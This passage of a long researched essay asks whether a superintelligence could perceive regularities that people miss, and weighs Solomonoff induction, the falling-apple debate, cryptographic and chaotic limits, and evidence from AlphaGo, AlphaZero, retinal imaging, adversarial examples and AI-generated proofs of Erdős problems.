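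An earlier post, Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), applies this to a pool of 100 million hypotheses. Singling one out takes 27 bits, since 26 bits cover only about 67 million. A test that passes one false hypothesis in a million supplies about 20 bits and leaves roughly a hundred candidates. Once a hypothesis has even odds, raising it to 99% takes only about seven more bits, so most of the evidence goes into finding the right hypothesis rather than confirming it. Yudkowsky inferred that Einstein must have had enough evidence to pick out his equations when he first wrote them down, and probably far more than an ideal reasoner would have needed.

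Robin Hanson replied that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein might just have been lucky. Luck does reduce the evidence any one person needs. If a thousand theorists used only 17 bits of evidence to narrow the 100 million hypotheses to the same thousand, and each backed a different one, one of them would be right.

The number of bits in a photograph is a poor guide to how many of them bear on gravity. An uncompressed image of a million pixels, at 24 bits each, contains 24 million bits. That is 3,000 times the roughly 8,000 bits that the equations of general relativity would take if they could be written as a one-kilobyte program. But neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another, and a bit that has no correlation with some quantity carries no information about it.

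### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency was Solomonoff induction, a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and each program that fits them gets a weight of

2^(−length of the program in bits)

The surviving programs then vote, in proportion to their weights, on what will come next. Each extra bit of length halves a program's vote.

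Suppose the data so far are "01" repeated 500 times. One program prints "01" forever and takes 20 bits. Another prints it 500 times, then prints only 1s, and takes 35 bits. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times the weight, so the method predicts that the next digit will be 0. A program that lists all thousand digits would need more than a thousand bits, so its weight would be negligible.

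*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), explains that this method is the best possible in the sense that, on average over all computable environments, it makes the fewest prediction mistakes, so no other method needs less data. A more specialised method may do better in a particular environment.

Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true for such a reasoner, which considers every computable theory, including any computable version of general relativity, before it has seen a single frame. The important question is how highly it ranks the theory. A program that reproduces the video also has to describe the apple, the light and the camera, and general relativity is ranked against much cruder theories that fit the same three pictures.

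Nobody can build this reasoner. Calculating the weights would require knowing which programs eventually produce the data and which run forever without doing so, and Turing's result rules that out. A computer can approximate the ideal by testing programs up to some length for a limited time, but every extra bit of length doubles the number of programs. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits. Testing them all at a billion billion a second would take 40,000 years, and testing those of 101 bits would take another 80,000.

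Practical learning systems avoid this search by looking only where an answer seems likely. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model on an enormous amount of text can roughly approximate the ideal, though they don't consider the argument conclusive.

### What three frames leave open

The most detailed criticism of the apple claim is *Could a Superintelligence Deduce General Relativity from a Falling Apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The essay grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its centre move further than those near its edges, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the other. That is enough to guess that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame shows that its speed is changing. After that, extra frames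 soon add very little. High resolution doesn't guarantee more information either, since even a 400-megapixel camera records almost nothing in a dark room with the lens cap on.

The frames show that the apple accelerates downward, but that doesn't establish that masses attract each other. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything above it, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations might rank it below all three.

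Watching two apples wouldn't help. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. In a vacuum, each would move a little over a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. The essay gives about a tenth of this distance, apparently because of a slip in dividing the force by the mass, but no webcam could detect either distance. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls it. To measure the attraction between two objects on Earth, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was just as specialised, and included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

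At the end of the essay, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and of grass were generated by software that used neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Readers replied that even a rendered apple is evidence, because somebody made it to resemble something, and perhaps few sets of physical laws would allow apples, grass and people who make pictures of them. Others thought the light in the images would be more informative than the apple's fall, since shadows, reflections and drops of water reveal something about optics. titotal answered that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. Another suggestion was that gravity should obviously weaken with the square of distance in a three-dimensional world. The reply was that this would be worth considering, but nothing in three frames shows gravity varying with distance.

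One reader argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that was thoroughly familiar with curved geometry. titotal thought this very unlikely without the evidence Einstein had about light and electromagnetism, because Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write, and a rule that everything falls at the same constant rate takes even fewer.

The formal theory doesn't settle this, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The difference in length between any two general-purpose languages is at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator. That difference stops mattering with enough data, but it could matter a great deal with three frames. If one language makes general relativity 100 bits shorter relative to Newton's theory than another language does, switching languages changes the odds between the two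 theories by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

titotal refutes the idea that a superintelligence could *deduce* general relativity from a few frames. The essay openly takes Yudkowsky to mean something close to this, and acknowledges a weaker reading on which the mind merely comes up with the equations. The weaker reading survives, and it isn't worthless. The accelerating spaceship, which titotal offers as a rival to Newton, is also close to the thought experiment from which Einstein began. A mind that listed it and explored its consequences might well reach his theory, although the apple could not confirm it. If the right theory were then one of a hundred equally likely candidates, seven well-chosen yes-or-no experiments might be enough to identify it. So better thinking could greatly reduce the number of experiments a scientist needs, but someone would still have to do the remaining ones.

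### Structure that looks like chance

A better mind would face another obstacle besides running out of data. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long series of digits that look like coin tosses. Suppose the key is 128 bits long and the output is a million bits. The key and the generator's code together describe the entire output. If the code takes 10,000 bits, this description is about one hundredth as long as the output, so the output is almost entirely structured.

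For someone who knows the code, slightly more than 128 bits of output would normally be enough to identify the key. An ideal reasoner could then predict the rest of the output perfectly. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a billion computers, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

A cleverer method wouldn't help either, if the generator is as strong as cryptographers intend. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which covers every test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. No such test can tell the output from real coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage, so no method within that limit can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography relies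 on the assumption that they do.

The argument from inefficiency has a gap. Yudkowsky showed that people find far less structure than the information in their data allows, but the pseudorandom generator shows that a mind can have all the information it needs and still be unable to do the computation. There can therefore be structure that no physically possible mind would perceive.

Unlike ciphers, the laws of physics were not designed to resist analysis, and scientists have discovered many of them. Much of what people can't yet predict may have causes that a better mind could find, but some of it may be pure chance, or as hard to unravel as a cipher. These three cases look the same to someone who has looked for a pattern and failed, so the failures of human science are weak evidence about whether a better mind would succeed.

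Limited computing power also makes some regularities more useful. Finzi and colleagues discuss Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rules include nothing about moving objects, but one arrangement of five live cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can immediately predict that an undisturbed glider will move 100 cells in 400 steps. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and wouldn't need the shortcut.

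The glider gives Yudkowsky's view some support. It follows entirely from the rules, and people found it by working out the rules' consequences, without any new observations of the world. A mind that could explore those consequences much further might find many more shortcuts of the same kind. Like Mahoney's self-rewriting program, it would still learn no arbitrary facts about the world this way.

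### Noise, chaos and human experts

Another limit comes from systems in which small errors grow. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that uncertainty accumulates as a forecast reaches further ahead, until extra computing power no longer helps. In weather forecasting, for example, if the error doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. People can still learn long-run patterns, such as how often it rains in London in April, even though they can't predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next year.

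Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts these limits but points out that they don't imply people are close to them. He starts from research finding that human experts rely on mental representations, built up through practice, that guide what they notice and expect. In one case, a firefighter leading a crew at a kitchen fire felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The real fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He first attributed the decision to extrasensory perception, but later worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire, and that the water had too little effect.

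This kind of expertise develops only where people get good feedback. Livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists don't. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein add that the available clues must have a stable relationship to what happens next. They consider individual share prices and long-term political events almost entirely unpredictable. Their evidence includes a fifteen-year study by Philip Tetlock, in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

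Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible. They may be right, since a war can depend on one person's decision. But the experts would also have failed if clues existed but were too faint or too numerous for people to use. An AI could study millions of past cases with their outcomes, whereas a parole officer seldom learns how most cases turned out.

Tetlock's later work shows that at least some predictive structure had gone unused. In the 2016 draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Greece would remain in the European Union until a given date. The best participants, the "superforecasters", had no special knowledge of most of the subjects, but they did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified material.

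Tetlock measured the forecasters' accuracy with the Brier score, on which a perfect forecaster gets 0 and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5. In the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, equivalent to always giving the actual outcome a probability of 65% and 57%, respectively. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07, equivalent to 81%, although that year's questions may not have been equally hard. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

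One of their main techniques was to break a question into the things that would have to happen for the answer to be yes or no, and to judge each separately. This is a form of mental simulation, one of the two abilities, along with pattern recognition, that Sotala thinks AI could improve. A computer could keep track of many more possibilities than a person can. Overall, he finds that the limits to prediction are real but leave room for AI to improve substantially on human intelligence. In the draft, he also suggested that AI might master fields that are currently too hard for people, but this suggestion is not in the abstract of the revised version.

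The superforecasters' questions mostly covered events less than a year or so away, so their success is weak evidence about forecasts decades ahead. Because people found the extra structure, its discovery also doesn't show whether there are regularities that people could never grasp.

### Could anything be closed to people?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. Some explanations may take too much time or memory for an unaided brain, but people can write things down and use computers. In his view, another mind could be faster or have a larger memory, but it could not understand a kind of thing that people cannot. If he is right, there is no step above people like the one Vinge saw between dogs and people.

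Sotala reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes a "quality superintelligence" from minds that are merely faster and from groups that outperform individuals. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. Bostrom illustrates such differences in quality with examples that include animals that fail to reach human abilities even after intensive training. On this view, a quality superintelligence might have insights as far out of reach for people as human language is for other animals.

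The two views predict different results when people try to learn what a machine has found, which can be tested with discoveries machines have already made. If Deutsch is right, a patient teacher should eventually get the idea across, and the student should be able to apply it to new cases. If Bostrom's possibility is real, students would at some point stop making progress, however long they studied and however good their notes were. One success would show only that people could learn that particular idea. Repeated failure would support Bostrom without proving him right, since a better explanation might still work.

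Deutsch's claim is also limited to explanations, and a regularity can be useful without one. Suppose the shortest accurate rule for predicting how some protein behaves has a billion interacting parts, and no simpler principle lies behind it. People could understand how somebody found the rule and why it is reliable, but still be unable to look at a new protein and see what the rule predicts. Deutsch could therefore be right about every explanation even if people could not, in practice, see many useful regularities.

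Time creates a similar difficulty. A person reading one step a second without sleep would need nearly 32,000 years to read an argument of a trillion steps. Successive generations could divide the reading, and a computer could check every step, but nobody would understand the whole argument unless someone found a shorter one. A mind a million times as fast could read it in under twelve days. Whether people could follow it "in principle" matters for a theory of what minds are, but makes little difference to someone who needs the answer this year. A large enough advantage in speed and memory could make the broad claim true even if Deutsch is right.

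People can sometimes use a discovery without understanding it. Searching for the generator's 128-bit key is hopeless, but if somebody supplied the key, an ordinary laptop could confirm within a second that it produces the million bits.

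## Have machines found regularities that people had missed?

Over the past decade, machines have found regularities that experts had missed in board games, medical photographs and mathematics. How far each case supports the broad claim depends on four things: whether experts had searched hard for the pattern or nobody had looked; whether the system improved itself, as a seed AI would, or people trained it by a fixed method; whether it perceived the pattern more or less at a glance or tried a huge number of possibilities; and whether people can learn the pattern once someone shows it to them.

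### Move 37

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, although players traditionally favoured the third or fourth. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move.

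AlphaGo could make this estimate because it had first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in human games. It then improved by playing against itself. People had studied Go for well over two thousand years, so move 37 is a clear case of something experts had looked for and missed. AlphaGo missed things too, and Lee won the fourth game after finding a move to which it had assigned about the same low probability.

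A later version of AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. He concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that within months, that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game. It was given only the rules and started with random moves. AlphaZero soon applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

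Both programs combine a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning. The search explores what might happen after those moves and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network so that it would have chosen that better move without searching. Over millions of games, the network's estimates come to reflect what the searches found.

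Elo ratings show how much AlphaGo Zero's network and search each contribute. DeepMind gave the full system a rating of 5,185, and no human player has exceeded 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Without search, the network rated only 3,055, well below the best people. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so the difference of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one. AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play therefore came from fast search guided by good perception, much like Yudkowsky's imaginary merger of Kasparov and Deep Blue.

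Perception alone can still produce strong play. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on positions that a strong search program had evaluated. The network then played fast online chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead.

AlphaZero is the closest of these systems to the feedback loop Yudkowsky described, because each improvement in its play gave it better games to learn from. But people wrote the learning procedure, and the program never changed it. This is weak self-improvement in the 2002 paper's terms, although it was fast and needed no human games.

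A superhuman program can also miss things that people see. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games. The opponent won by getting KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. A strong amateur then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

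### What Go players learned

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. For example, if the player's move gave a 49% chance and the program's would have given 52%, the player had lost three percentage points.

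Human play improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had recorded in the same position, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

Players might have improved then for some other reason, such as better teaching. *Computers and chess masters* describes two studies that make this less likely. In one, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until players gained access to a free program of this type. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points in less than two years, with younger players improving more. In the other, Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

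Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the machine's openings without understanding them. The comparison with army players shows that the programs caused the improvement, but not whether players understood the moves or only memorised them. New moves were also associated with better play, which suggests some understanding, since a player who departs from known sequences soon has no memorised moves to rely on.

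Human play was also becoming more like the machine's before the machine existed. *Hybrid social learning* reports that when researchers replayed 300 years of human games, the human moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more often over time, with a steep rise after 2017. People had apparently been finding some of the same regularities for centuries, but much more slowly.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

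*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether people can learn what a machine has found. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, distinguishes knowledge found only in machines from knowledge found only in humans and knowledge common to both, and gives move 37 as an example of the first kind.

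AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in the space of these lists that distinguished positions along AlphaZero's chosen line of play from those along worse lines. Each direction was a candidate concept, but it had no name or explanation.

They then filtered the candidate concepts for those that were teachable and new. They tested teachability by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checking whether it chose the right moves in other such positions. They tested novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games captured the concept better than patterns from human games.

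Four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions illustrating the surviving concepts. They then studied more positions along with the moves AlphaZero would play, and finally tried to solve positions they had not seen before. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack, but that this knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

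The result is encouraging, but four is a very small sample. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to do better or worse by luck, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study had no control group that practised without AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to unusual positions. It also measured only whether players found particular moves, not whether they won more games afterwards.

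The teachability filter removed any concept that the student network failed to learn, and these may be the ones people would find hardest. The experiment therefore shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it doesn't estimate how many.

### What the eye reveals

Ophthalmologists routinely examine the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, but they did not know that a photograph of it shows whether the patient is a man or a woman. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), Poplin and colleagues trained a neural network on images from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time.

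A doctor who examined 30 patients a day, 250 days a year, would need 38 years to see this many. But the doctor would already know each patient's sex and would have no reason to look for signs of it. Experts had missed the pattern without really looking for it, so this is a weaker example than move 37. The network did perceive the pattern directly, though, because classifying a photograph involves no search through alternatives.

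At first, nobody could say what the network was using. Korot and colleagues (2021) found that a similar network did considerably worse on eyes with disease of the fovea, the small central area that gives sharp vision. This suggested that some of the evidence was in the fovea.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari and colleagues (2023) proposed 14 differences between male and female eyes, based on images showing which regions influenced a neural network. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again on a third set. Male eyes had longer, more branched blood vessels, for example, and a darker area around the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

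They then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance and who improved substantially after the training. Within five years, people could learn part of what had been an unexplained machine ability. The five features may not account for everything the network detects, and the rest might be many faint clues that can't be described briefly.

### Pictures with the wrong labels

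Some patterns that image classifiers use look meaningless to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues started with small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships. They altered each one so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a trained classifier assign it to a different class. They then relabelled each picture with its new class, so a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new classifier on the result.

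To a person, almost every label in this collection looked wrong. Yet the new classifier was right about 63% of the time when the researchers tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave each class its own fixed wrong label, so the visible contents of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still got about 44% right. The slight alterations must have contained information that also helped with ordinary photographs.

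Others have since questioned what that information was. In a 2019 reply in the journal *Distill*, Eric Wallace pointed out that the wrong labels came from a trained classifier, so the new classifier might have been copying the old one's knowledge. He showed that a classifier can learn something useful from another's mistakes even on unaltered photographs. In the same discussion, Preetum Nakkiran made alterations that fool a classifier without containing any useful pattern.

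Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these hidden patterns became largely useless when systems learned from images by other methods. The patterns may therefore depend heavily on one style of training and be less a part of the visible world than the original paper's title implied.

The alterations also influence people somewhat. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed volunteers two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Their answers agreed with the classifier more often than chance, even though the changes were tiny.

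These experiments showed that a system can use predictive patterns that people wouldn't consciously notice. But the patterns helped with a task that people already do very well and made the classifiers easy to fool, so a regularity that people overlook is not necessarily a deep one.

### From lost papers to new proofs

Mathematics is a better test, because people have searched for the answers and a proof can settle whether a machine has found one. Many recent cases involve questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who published hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues Erdős's questions on a website.

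The first big announcement, in October 2025, was a mistake. An OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found published answers that he had missed, which is useful, but in these cases somebody had already seen the regularity.

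Real solutions followed within months. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal model had applied tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully used on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Tim Gowers, who wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a human had written it.

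People could learn from this proof. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove one version of another Erdős conjecture.

### Testing machines on 68 open problems

Company announcements don't reveal how often a model fails. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measures this using 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them because a human solution to any one would deserve publication in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

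A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, and the four other models settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, Astra settled three more:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
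| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. All the attempts together, including these, cost over $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) called such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon". Requiring Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. The unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

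Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest of *n* whole numbers can be if every selection of them must have a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best sets previously found, it was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes if *n* is large enough. Bloom then recast the argument in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural.

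Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, concerns networks of points joined by lines. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture states that if a network has *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 lines, it contains every tree with *k* points, for any *k* up to *n*. For example, a network of 100 points and 101 lines must contain every tree with four points.

Astra's proof considers every possible order of the *n* points and, for each order, counts the lines that meet the first point. Each point comes first in (*n* − 1)! orders, and each of the *m* lines has two ends, so the total count is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!. The proof then shows, by building up the tree one step at a time, that if the network lacks some tree with *k* points, the total can be at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. Dividing both numbers by (*n* − 1)! gives

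2*m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*

A network with more lines than this must therefore contain the tree. Bloom described the proof as "surprisingly short and elegant". Specialists had missed it for 64 years, although they can follow it without learning any new mathematics.

Problem 126 concerns how many primes must divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair of *n* different whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *n*. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of *n*. Ignoring constant factors, a million numbers would guarantee about 1,000 primes instead of about 14. Bloom thought Astra's four successful attempts contained three different arguments, all elementary and fairly short.

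He considered the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five and expected people to need some time to understand how it relates to existing work.

### New ideas or old ones combined?

Mathematicians often find that the machines' proofs combine known ideas. OpenAI announced ten results by Astra on August 1, 2026, before the Erdős benchmark. Experts complained that two of the most exciting used earlier work without properly citing it, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One of the two improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions, and it depended on an argument that the mathematician Stephen Miller published with a collaborator in 2016.

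The other showed that not every group, a kind of algebraic structure, can be approximated in a particular way by simpler ones. Its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

The computer scientist Henry Yuen had a similar reaction to a third result from August. He had proved a weaker version in 2016 and left the stronger one open. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the new proof begins where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that specialists in other fields probably know "in some collective fashion".

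This description may explain much of the machines' success. The necessary pieces can be in print for years without any one person knowing them all. A model trained on much of the literature has been trained on most of those pieces, and it can keep trying combinations long after a person would have given up. But it can't try them all, since a proof that required four ideas from a list of 10,000 would leave over 400 trillion possible sets. A system that solves such problems for a few hundred dollars must be good at selecting ideas that work together.

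In other cases, people overlooked an approach because of habit. Erdős problem 1196 asks about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Since a 1935 paper by Erdős, mathematicians working on such sets had always translated the question into probability. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro generated a proof that skipped this translation and directly used a standard tool from number theory. Quanta Magazine also reports that AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had claimed could not exist. That paper now appears to be wrong, and it may have discouraged people from looking.

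A proof that combines known ideas can still reveal a regularity that nobody had seen. Human mathematicians also largely combine known ideas, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take a long time to distinguish a significant new idea from repackaged work. But this kind of success suggests that machines draw on more of the literature and are more persistent than people, and it gives little support to the possibility that they perceive kinds of things people cannot.

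### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers roughly 9% of them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The prompt included an instruction to resolve the problem even if it was open, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of OpenAI's publicly available service.

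The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which would determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is about the zeros of a particular function, which are the inputs where the function equals zero. All the zeros still in question lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and according to the hypothesis they are all on the line at 1/2. Previously, nobody could rule out zeros in a strip of any fixed width along the edges. The new proof rules out zeros above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8.

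As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. For primes below 10²⁴, this limit is about 10²¹, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would give about 10¹². Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said the result would be "an instant Fields Medal" for a human (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

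*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how far people had checked the release by October 10. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* gives a lower count of 127 problems (34%). The two counts may differ in date or method.

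A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release as a whole. The Riemann result is better supported than most. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

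OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Results without Lean proofs can also depend on one another. For example, OpenAI claims to have proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

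Even the proof about primes may contain few new ideas. The paper says it makes two existing methods compatible, although it also introduces a new sieve, a technique for filtering whole numbers. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" of a kind nobody had expected without a proof of the full hypothesis. The regularity is therefore important and surprising to experts, however original the method is.

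Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the work was search, because the company published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results and did not identify the problems the model failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) provides a fairer measure, because Bloom chose its 68 conjectures in advance. By October 29, after about two months, people or machines had settled 17 of them, a quarter of the list. Many of the 17 were settled through OpenAI's release.

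### An enzyme system with a disputed discoverer

Discoveries are much harder to judge when no computer can check the answer, as in biology. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a find by the company's Claude model. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as an unusual repeating sequence in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

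About 950 Claude agents examined a DNA database for 21 hours, or more than two years of continuous work for one agent. They found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports. One agent noticed short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

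The enzyme was already known. Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein of unknown function, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A group at the University of Copenhagen disputed this. One member said that the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's result matched the group's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

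According to the Copenhagen group's account, experts had not missed the pattern. If the group's conversations influenced the model, Claude may have reproduced an observation that people had already made. Otherwise, the agents found in a day what specialists had found before them. Nobody knows what the system does, and Anthropic's preprint has not been peer reviewed. Still, the search shows that machines can examine far more data than a person could and pick out something specialists find interesting.

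### What people missed and what they cannot follow

Yudkowsky's broad claim requires the world to contain a great deal of structure that people could have found but hadn't. The mathematical results make this part of the claim much more credible. Mathematics clearly does contain a great deal of such structure, and some of it was easy to find. The proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture required no new observations and can be outlined in less than a page.

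None of these systems found such structure by redesigning itself. People trained them, and even AlphaZero kept the learning procedure it started with. The same is true of language models that help improve programs, such as the one in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. So far, the evidence better fits Sutton's view that learning and search, with enough computing power, can find what people miss.

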